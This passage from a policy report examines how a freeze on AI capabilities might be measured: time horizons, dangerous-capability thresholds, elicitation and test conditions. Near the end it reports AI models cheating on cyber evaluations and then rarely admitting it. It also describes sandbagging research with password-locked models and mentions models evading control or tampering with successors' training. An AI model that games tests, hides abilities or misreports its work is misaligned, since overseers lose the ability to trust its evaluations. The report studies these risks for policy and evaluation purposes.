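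Work that a program can't score is a bigger gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score work. A cap on the time horizon would not measure that improvement, even though judgement may be what today's models lack.

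### Error margins in months

METR (2026) wrote that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The interval therefore spans a factor of four, or two doublings, which is about seven months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. A model whose true horizon is at the bottom of the interval could receive the same measured horizon as one built seven months later.

METR (2026) published new estimates for older models the same month. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the figures for Opus 4.6, which came out soon afterwards. The last column shows how long the recent trend would take to cross each interval:

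| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 8 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 13 months |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because it could do most of the tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that researchers had guessed the length of many of the longest ones. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

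The estimated length of task a model can complete depends most on which tasks are used to measure it. In January METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new suite would have put GPT-5 over a three-hour cap that it had met in December.

A small group of tasks can also change a model's score substantially. In a March analysis of its method, METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours on the whole suite but 7 hours 11 minutes when tasks with public descriptions were excluded. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems that the model was unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those problems.

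A model's measured time horizon can fall when the model improves. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and such failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the task length at which it predicts 50% success. When METR replaced the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A 10-hour cap would therefore ban the actual model but allow a version that was better at easy tasks. Regulators could prevent this by fixing the curve's slope, β, in advance, because extra successes can then only raise the horizon. This wouldn't reduce accuracy, since a single slope for all models predicted unseen results better than any other method METR tried.

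Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than measuring either alone, because a suite that happens to contain unusually easy tasks raises both models' scores. Inspectors could therefore run the strongest permitted model alongside each new one, as with the anchor models for an index. But METR says that this makes the error bars only "a bit smaller", and sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

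Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model can therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A cap at 10 minutes would be of little use, since a small improvement could carry a model far past it. A cap of several hours avoids this problem.

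### Hours of software work and hours of other work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, using recorded or estimated human times. Horizons for contest mathematics, science questions and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

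This is mixed evidence for a cap on general capability. Within the cluster, a software horizon was a fair guide to progress in mathematics and science, but outside it the same model's horizons can differ by orders of magnitude. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, though its software horizon was about two hours.

The rates also differ between domains. Before METR's November update, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gave doubling times of seven months for software and five months for cybersecurity. At those rates, cybersecurity horizons would grow about four times as much as software horizons over three years, so a regulator who tracked only software would underestimate the growth in hacking ability.

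For some tasks, the time a person needs predicts almost nothing about how hard the task is for a model. METR found that models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, perhaps because answering doesn't take more steps when the video is longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly but are hard for models, and other tasks that would take people extremely long but models little time. Epoch AI gives the example of a model quickly finding information in texts that most people would need days to read. A regulator who counted such searches could give a fairly weak model a horizon of several days.

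A broader measure would need a separate horizon, with its own limit, for each domain where the time a task takes humans predicts whether a model will succeed. Averaging the horizons would be a mistake, because software horizons, measured in hours, would dominate computer-use horizons, measured in minutes.

### Whose hours, and what kind of work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that its timings depend on a very small, biased sample of people.

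METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real work. The tasks have clear goals, mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and none requires dealing with other people or agents. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for this "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though performance on these was improving about as fast as on the tidier ones.

The choice of people to time matters even more. When METR tested models on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The models' success was in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours may take someone who knows the project between half an hour and an hour and a half, so a legal cap would have to specify whose hours count.

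Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside AI companies show far shorter horizons than METR's trend implies. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and 35% of those needing four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, roughly a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. That gap is within the range between contractors and maintainers, so the two figures may conflict less than Naam suggests. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, which implies that the horizon on real work doubled about every five months, though an estimate from two points is rough.

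METR's main defence against its critics is that the study was meant to measure the rate of progress, and that even a tenfold error in every horizon would hardly change that rate. This is a good answer for forecasting, but it doesn't help with a freeze, which depends on the capability level of one particular model.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that models still have plenty of room to improve at 80%. A regulator could cap the 80% horizon instead. The relevant tasks would then be shorter, and METR has timed more people on shorter tasks. But the 80% horizon is more sensitive to the choice of curve, and reasonable alternatives increased it by up to a factor of two for recent models. A 99% horizon can't be measured yet, since METR estimates that this would require about 300 very different tasks in each length range.

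### A limit of eight hours

An 8-hour cap would forbid the best public models of November 2026. The gap between 8 and 27 hours is about 1.75 doublings, or six months of progress, and is smaller than the usual error interval.

Whether some older models would be legal depends on how the cap is worded. If the cap applies to central estimates, Opus 4.5 is legal at 5.3 hours and Opus 4.6 is illegal at 12 hours. If inspectors must be confident that a model exceeds the cap, Opus 4.6 is legal too, because its interval starts at 5.3 hours. If the developer must show that a model is below the cap, Opus 4.5 becomes illegal, because its interval reaches 12 hours. If inspectors use only private tasks, the central estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to just over seven hours.

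The rule wouldn't stop anyone from running a model for longer than eight hours, because the horizon measures a task's difficulty for people. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. The rule also wouldn't limit the total amount of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a company could legally run thousands of copies of a permitted model on such problems at once.

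Like any test of a finished model, this one can only be run after training. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks per model, partly to check whether the model cheated.

None of the freeze proposals described so far sets its limit in hours. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cite horizons as evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering. But they propose thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and don't suggest a maximum horizon.

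### The three test cases

A protein model trained from scratch can't attempt METR's tasks, so it has no time horizon and stays legal. A coding specialist is harder to handle, as it is under a loss cap that uses code as the test text. If it completes 20-hour programming tasks half the time, it far exceeds an 8-hour cap without being general. A time horizon based on software tasks is worse at distinguishing specialists from general models than a broad benchmark index, which would at least include the model's failures in other fields.

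When a developer trains a permitted general model further on one domain, the effect on its measured horizon depends on the domain. Months of training on formal proofs would not change the horizon unless the model also became better at programming, which is roughly what a freeze needs. But if that training also made the model better at medicine, law and persuasion, a horizon measured on software tasks could miss all of it. Training on software creates the opposite error, because the horizon rises even if nothing else improves. The few machine-learning problems that added almost five hours to the estimate for Opus 4.6 show how narrow such a gain can be.

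A general model with unchanged weights can exceed the cap when it gets better tools or more thinking time, because METR measures the model together with the software that runs it. Testing under fixed conditions would keep the model legal, as it would with a cap on a benchmark index.

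## Caps set by tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with a specific severe harm. A cap based on such tests would forbid a short list of abilities, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, carrying out advanced cyberattacks, automating AI research and evading human control, and allow all others. Developers could keep improving their models at law, medicine and mathematics, and general capability could rise until a model gained one of the forbidden abilities.

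A cap set by tests for dangerous capabilities limits general capability only loosely. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so as models get much better at most things, they will probably get better at hacking too and eventually cross a danger threshold. But nobody can predict how generally capable a model will be when it crosses one.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers with published safety policies, which set thresholds that trigger extra precautions. OpenAI (2026) announced on releasing GPT-6 Astra that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A freeze with the same threshold would have made Astra illegal. Anthropic's first policy was closer to a freeze because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections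 in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't commit the company to following them alone.

### From a threat scenario to a verdict

Evaluators start by imagining who the attackers are, what resources they have and where they would get stuck. For a known biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic imagines people with an undergraduate science degree. For a novel one, it imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Without AI help, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

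Evaluators use proxy tasks, which need similar skills but are safe, because running the scenario itself would mean asking volunteers to make a weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests that used knowledge questions, long virology tasks, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials.

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Suppose 40 novices attempt a proxy task with only the internet, and 40 others also have the model. Four succeed without the model and eight succeed with it, a difference of 10 percentage points. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +26 points, so the model may be useless or may help a great deal. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side of the estimate would take about 380 people in each group.

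Experts then have to judge whether success at the proxy tasks would carry over to a real attack, and how much help from a model is too much. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out Opus 4 giving dangerous help with weapons, and released the model under stricter safeguards.

Cybersecurity tests can be more realistic, because a model can attack copies of real software in a closed environment. In its account of its preparations for Astra, OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to the level below, "High", for requiring a model to automate cyber operations, since models may help human hackers enormously before they can replace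 them.

### Why absence gets harder to show

A single success shows that a model can do something, but repeated failures only put an upper bound on its success rate. If a model fails n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is about 3/n. After 300 failures, the rate could still be 1%, which would give an attacker who can try 100 times a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The bound also assumes that the evaluators' prompts, tools and extra training are as good as the attacker's, and that the model doesn't underperform when it detects a test.

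Evaluators can easily show that a weak model lacks a dangerous capability. If it can't answer textbook questions, it can't guide a weapons project, so they don't need to run harder tests. Once a model passes the easy tests, the case that it lacks the capability depends on fewer and harder tests.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In June, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, it said its conclusion that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-funded attackers. MCNAIR's outside review of the next version, Mythos 5.1, found that the verdict on novel weapons depended mostly on exercises run by people. The newest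 automated test for novel weapons that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

When a company is unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it can act as if the model has. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, and OpenAI also spoke of being unable to "rule out" Critical cyber capability before any of its models had officially reached that level. Under a freeze, the same caution would ban models that might be harmless, and developers would fight those bans much harder than they resist extra safeguards.

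### What the companies' thresholds leave open

The three leading developers all have thresholds for biology and AI research. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The newest version of Google DeepMind's policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose a higher risk of severe harm without extra protections.

| Company | Help with biological weapons | Automated AI research |
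|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons: significant help to people with a basic technical background. Novel weapons: the model replaces scarce experts for a well-funded team. | The model could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI. |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could complete the whole process without people. | High: as useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: full automation, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. |
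| Google DeepMind (September 2025 wording) | Enough help to attackers with low or medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale. | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, or full automation of any Google AI research team at comparable cost. |

Most of the terms that decide a case, including "significant", "meaningful" and "substantially", have no number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level for biology could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That flexibility is reasonable for a company managing its own risks, but in a treaty it would invite a dispute over every strong model.

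A freeze also needs a fixed baseline for measuring uplift. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If evaluators compared each new model only with the one before it, they could miss significant uplift that built up through many small improvements.

Two companies can give different ratings to models of similar strength. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which describes the November system card, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below its top cyber tier, which requires a model to conduct whole operations autonomously, develop novel attacks and adapt to stay inside a target's systems. The companies define their tiers differently, so the ratings can't be used to tell which model is better at hacking.

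A threshold for evading human control is harder still to apply to a model by itself. Anthropic's version covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The first two conditions depend on the user, so the same model could meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors, but not on a student's laptop.

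If a freeze used the lower biology thresholds, it would ban models that are already on sale. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic sells the same model widely as Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block dangerous biology requests. A rule based on capability would treat Mythos and Fable alike, but a rule based on the help customers can get might permit Fable, at least until someone stole the weights or got around the safeguards.

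### The biology verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

The reasoning in the Mythos 5.2 card, from 9 November 2026, shows how much a negative verdict can depend on one weakness. Anthropic gave participants 16 hours with the model to work on one of two scenarios, one involving a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) and the other rare earths (a group of metals). Graders scored the written reports.

Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the slightly older Opus 5.5. By the 15-day estimate, the model made participants about seven times as fast, assuming eight-hour working days. Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the first and 14 in the second thought they couldn't have finished within the time limit without the model.

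But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best report overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts. Anthropic found that the model often cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. The company concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but had poor judgement about which technical details mattered, and placed it below the threshold for novel weapons.

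thezvi agrees with the verdict but asks what result would have changed it. This is a fair complaint. The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% from one model to the next without affecting the outcome, and Anthropic hadn't named a feasibility score that would. The estimates also come from graders and participants imagining the work without the model, which is weaker evidence than a control group. MCNAIR found that the verdict on Mythos 5.1 had likewise depended mainly on the model's failures of strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Judgement may well improve too, since METR has found models getting better at work that is hard to score.

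### Doubling the pace of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more precise because it includes a number. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings three times more compute and three times better algorithms, a ninefold gain in effective compute. A year at double that rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and a year at 1.9 times the rate would bring about a 65-fold gain.

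The number applies to progress in AI capabilities, but until April 2026 readers could also take the policy to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The same METR investigation estimated that the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the staff were even roughly right, the company would have far exceeded the threshold on the productivity reading.

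With the estimate so close to two, experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered it plausible that models from July already had. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Its central estimate of the acceleration was 1.88, but when it refitted the trend 100 times to see how much the result varied, 32 of the refits gave two or more. thezvi considers Anthropic's judgment unjustified.

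A day after the date on the card, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how both statements could be true. The card was about one model, while the filing relied on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration.

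This criterion is awkward for a freeze because a company's pace of research isn't a property of any one model. If the company crossed the line, an inspector wouldn't know from that which model to forbid. Regulators could forbid the company to use its newest models for AI research, but that would limit use rather than capability. Or they could keep only Anthropic's other criterion, whether models could replace the whole research staff, but research might then speed up enormously before any model met it.

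Outsiders would also need better access to evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. A rival government would be very unlikely to accept a verdict if it couldn't see the evidence behind it.

### Testing a model after hostile training

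A developer that releases a model's weights can't control what others train it to do, so testing only the released version may understate the danger. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case for gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, by training it as an attacker might.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained one version of a model to be as capable as possible in biology, using reinforcement learning on relevant tasks and letting it browse the web. They trained another version on hacking contests, where it had to break into practice systems to find hidden text. They then compared both versions with other models on the tests OpenAI uses for severe risks.

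The trained versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in both fields. They may have been slightly better at biology than other downloadable models, but not enough to advance the frontier substantially. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers agreed that neither version reached High, even after training with some of the industry's best methods. These results contributed to the decision to release the model.

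A skilled team tried to train the model to be dangerous and fell short, which is better evidence that it lacks dangerous capabilities than a set of failed prompts. Inspectors enforcing a freeze could require the same test for any model whose weights might leak, which probably means all of them. The test would cover only the training methods available at the time. Nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded, so an attacker in 2027 could start from the same weights with better methods.

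OpenAI's second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of downloadable models. On most tests, another downloadable model already scored about as well. Comparing a new model with existing ones is a sensible way for a company to decide whether to release it, but a poor standard for a freeze because the baseline rises with every release. Inspectors would also have to guard or destroy the hostile versions they had trained, because a successful test would produce a model that the freeze forbids.

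### Biological design models

Biological design models can be dangerous even though they can't hold a conversation. They learn from protein or DNA sequences and propose new ones, which helps researchers develop drugs and enzymes. The danger of a chatbot is that it might guide a novice through known work, whereas a design model is mainly useful to people who can already make and test what it proposes.

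Models trained on biological data need much less compute than leading language models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI therefore required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The protein model ESM3 took just over 10^24 FLOP to train, about ten times the biological threshold but far below the general one. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a training run at the biological threshold would cost around $100,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

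A low compute threshold would also have covered many harmless models. That mattered less when developers only had to report them, but a ban should depend on what a model can design. Evaluators can't test this with questions in English, so they would have to score the model's designs, using harmless targets as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Developers can also leave the sequences of dangerous viruses out of the training data.

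A general model may be able to run a design model, so testing the two separately isn't enough. Anthropic's definition of help with novel weapons includes designing the agent as well as producing and spreading it. Evaluators should therefore test a general model with the best design tools available, since a real team would have them.

### Testing before training ends

The main objection to these caps, which led MIRI to prefer compute limits, is that a test of a finished model comes too late. Even internal testing carries risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that an incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

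Developers reply that they can test a model at checkpoints, which are saved copies from different points in training. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 this way. If a checkpoint does too well, the developer can stop the run before the model reaches the forbidden level.

A cap set by capability tests works only if the tests give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from that level. But in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't confidently predict one. It also extended the time between tests from three months to six, because rushed testing was worse at revealing what models could do.

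At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, developers would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months. At the doubled rate, 81-fold a year, they would use it up in about five months, before the next test was due. A freeze would therefore need to schedule tests by the amount of training instead of by the calendar.

The most important tests for the strongest models are also slow. Inspectors can run automated questions at every checkpoint, but they can't repeat an uplift trial with hundreds of people that often. A workable scheme would use quick tests with a lower limit during training, pause any run that exceeded it, and run the slower tests before letting training continue. Google DeepMind already uses early-warning evaluations and applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added "tracked" capability levels in some domains.

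Checkpoints therefore resolve much of the objection for biology and hacking. They help little with a threshold on the pace of AI research, because the evidence for that is a trend across several finished models. Zinner reports that Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened.

### The three test cases

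Under this kind of cap, a specialised model trained from scratch is legal unless its speciality is on the forbidden list. A protein model that can't design anything dangerous would pass, however much compute it took to train, but one that could design a novel weapon would fail even though it has no general capability. None of the other four measures would reliably catch that model, because none of them tests for dangerous capabilities.

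If a developer trains a permitted general model further on one domain, whether the model stays legal again depends on the domain. Further training on biology could make it illegal even if it improved at nothing else. Months of training on formal proofs would leave it legal even if it also became much better at planning, law and medicine, as long as it didn't exceed the limits for hacking or AI research. A freeze on general capability is supposed to stop that broad improvement.

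A general model can cross a capability threshold without new training if it gets better tools or more thinking time, because the thresholds are defined by what people can do with its help. For example, a model might fail to design a working protein by itself but succeed once somebody connects it to a design program. Inspectors might not find out that it had crossed the threshold unless they tested it again with the new tool.

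## How tools, thinking time and test conditions change a fixed model's score

A model can score much higher a year after its developer fixed its weights, because people run it for longer, connect it to better software or use many copies of it. Caps on compute and pretraining loss don't capture these gains, while the result of a capability test depends partly on how the inspector runs the test. Researchers call the effort to bring out what a model can do "elicitation", which includes the prompt, the tools, the computing time and sometimes extra training.

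### Longer runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, varied how many tokens a model could use on each of its hacking tasks, counting everything the model read and wrote, including its reasoning. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, the increase from 2 to 14 hours equals about 13 months of progress, with no change to the weights.

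Success rates on these tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In an example from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. Most users could afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

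Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight token limit cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI found that models use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. Its simulated attack on a company network takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Extra time helps much less with some kinds of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow:

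| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

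The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, though, scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The same increase in budget could therefore push a model over a cap based on mathematics but not over one based on medicine.

Newer models also make better use of long runs. AISI found that the past year's upward trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper when models had 50 million tokens per task than when they had 2.5 million. Two models that score about the same in a short test may score very differently in a long one, which makes it harder for an inspector to decide whether a new model is stronger than an old one.

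### Better tools and agent software

Agent software runs a model in a loop, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and stores its notes between steps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such additions with ordinary training. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40% on a test without a tool and 55% with it. If a model without the tool would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training to score 55%, the tool's "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

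Most of the techniques reviewed in "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" raised scores as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and many matched an increase of more than 20-fold. Some required fine-tuning, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost, but others didn't change the weights. Showing the model a few solved examples improved its scores on one set of language tests as much as using more than 26 times the training compute. Asking it to reason step by step was worth more than 9 times the compute on many tests, and agent software was worth more than 10 times on a programming test. Step-by-step reasoning also raised running costs about tenfold, and the agent software raised them about 80-fold.

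These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues calculated them from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains were also often limited to one domain, whereas more training compute helps with nearly everything. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, so today's scores already include part of the benefit.

The AISI studies from 2026 measure gains in hours and percentage points instead of training compute. AISI couldn't separate the effect of agent software from the model's own ability to use a long run, so the studies don't show how much the software contributes. McFadyen and colleagues used one deliberately simple program throughout and treat their results as a lower bound on what better software could achieve. Under a freeze, better agent software would be one of the few legal ways to sell a stronger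 product, so companies would probably work on it much harder than they do now.

### Many copies at once

The simplest way to use many copies is to have each attempt the same task. If one copy succeeds 20% of the time, ten independent copies have an 89% chance of at least one success. This helps only if there is a way to recognise the right answer. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do that, but good business advice is much harder to recognise.

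McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them was right. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten shorter runs than with one long one.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent restarts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because ten times as many tries are ten times as likely to include the best result. Single long sessions kept improving over the whole range, but their gains eventually fell below that rate, so past a certain length it is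 better to start another session than to continue.

Copies can also divide a job or work on different jobs. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A capability score, like METR's time horizon, does not measure this output.

### Why a score is a lower bound

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what someone could get it to do with more effort. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get such answers from it. A prompt that contains a French-English dictionary isn't a reasonable way to test whether a model can translate French words, because the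 prompt supplies the answers.

Nobody can try every prompt or every tool, so a test score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do. If the score is still rising when the token budget runs out, the true figure is higher by an unknown amount. A cap needs an upper bound, which neither test scores nor pretraining loss provides.

Cheating is an exception to the lower-bound rule, because it can make a model look more capable than it is. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each and caught all five cheating. Some looked up answers online and others probed the testing software. When asked, they admitted cheating less than half the time. Inspectors would need to read the records of successful runs before declaring a model illegal.

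### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can measure how well elicitation works by trying it on a model they built to have a known ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to solve problems well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had only poor examples but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning still restored most of the ability, provided the examples weren't too bad.

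*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test at AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability, and another team had to identify them. After 160 person-hours of trying prompts, reading transcripts and examining the models' internals, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

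Restoring the hidden ability proved easier than detecting that it was hidden. Training on one correct solution brought back full performance on that kind of task in both models. In one of them, training raised the score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. A model with no hidden ability also gained 10 points on hard science questions after training, which is partly why the second team kept wrongly flagging such models.

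An inspector enforcing a freeze has less need to know why a model's lower score was low, since the inspector can use the highest score either way. But the overshoot matters, because a developer could fairly object that the extra 22 points came from the inspector's training and that customers will never see them. The objection is weaker if the weights might leak, because a thief could do the same training.

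Work from 2026 suggests that inspectors need several methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with a technique of its own. On five models that had only an instruction to underperform, however, recovery ranged from 24% to 100%. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared methods on four versions of a small model from the French company Mistral, two locked with a password and two by another technique. The "instruct" versions had training in following instructions. The table gives the accuracy each method reached:

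| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Other lock, base | Other lock, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Light fine-tuning | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Altering selected internal components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

No method was best on all four. Prompting beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models, the reverse of what happened in AISI's game. An inspector who relied on only one standard technique could miss half of what a model can do.

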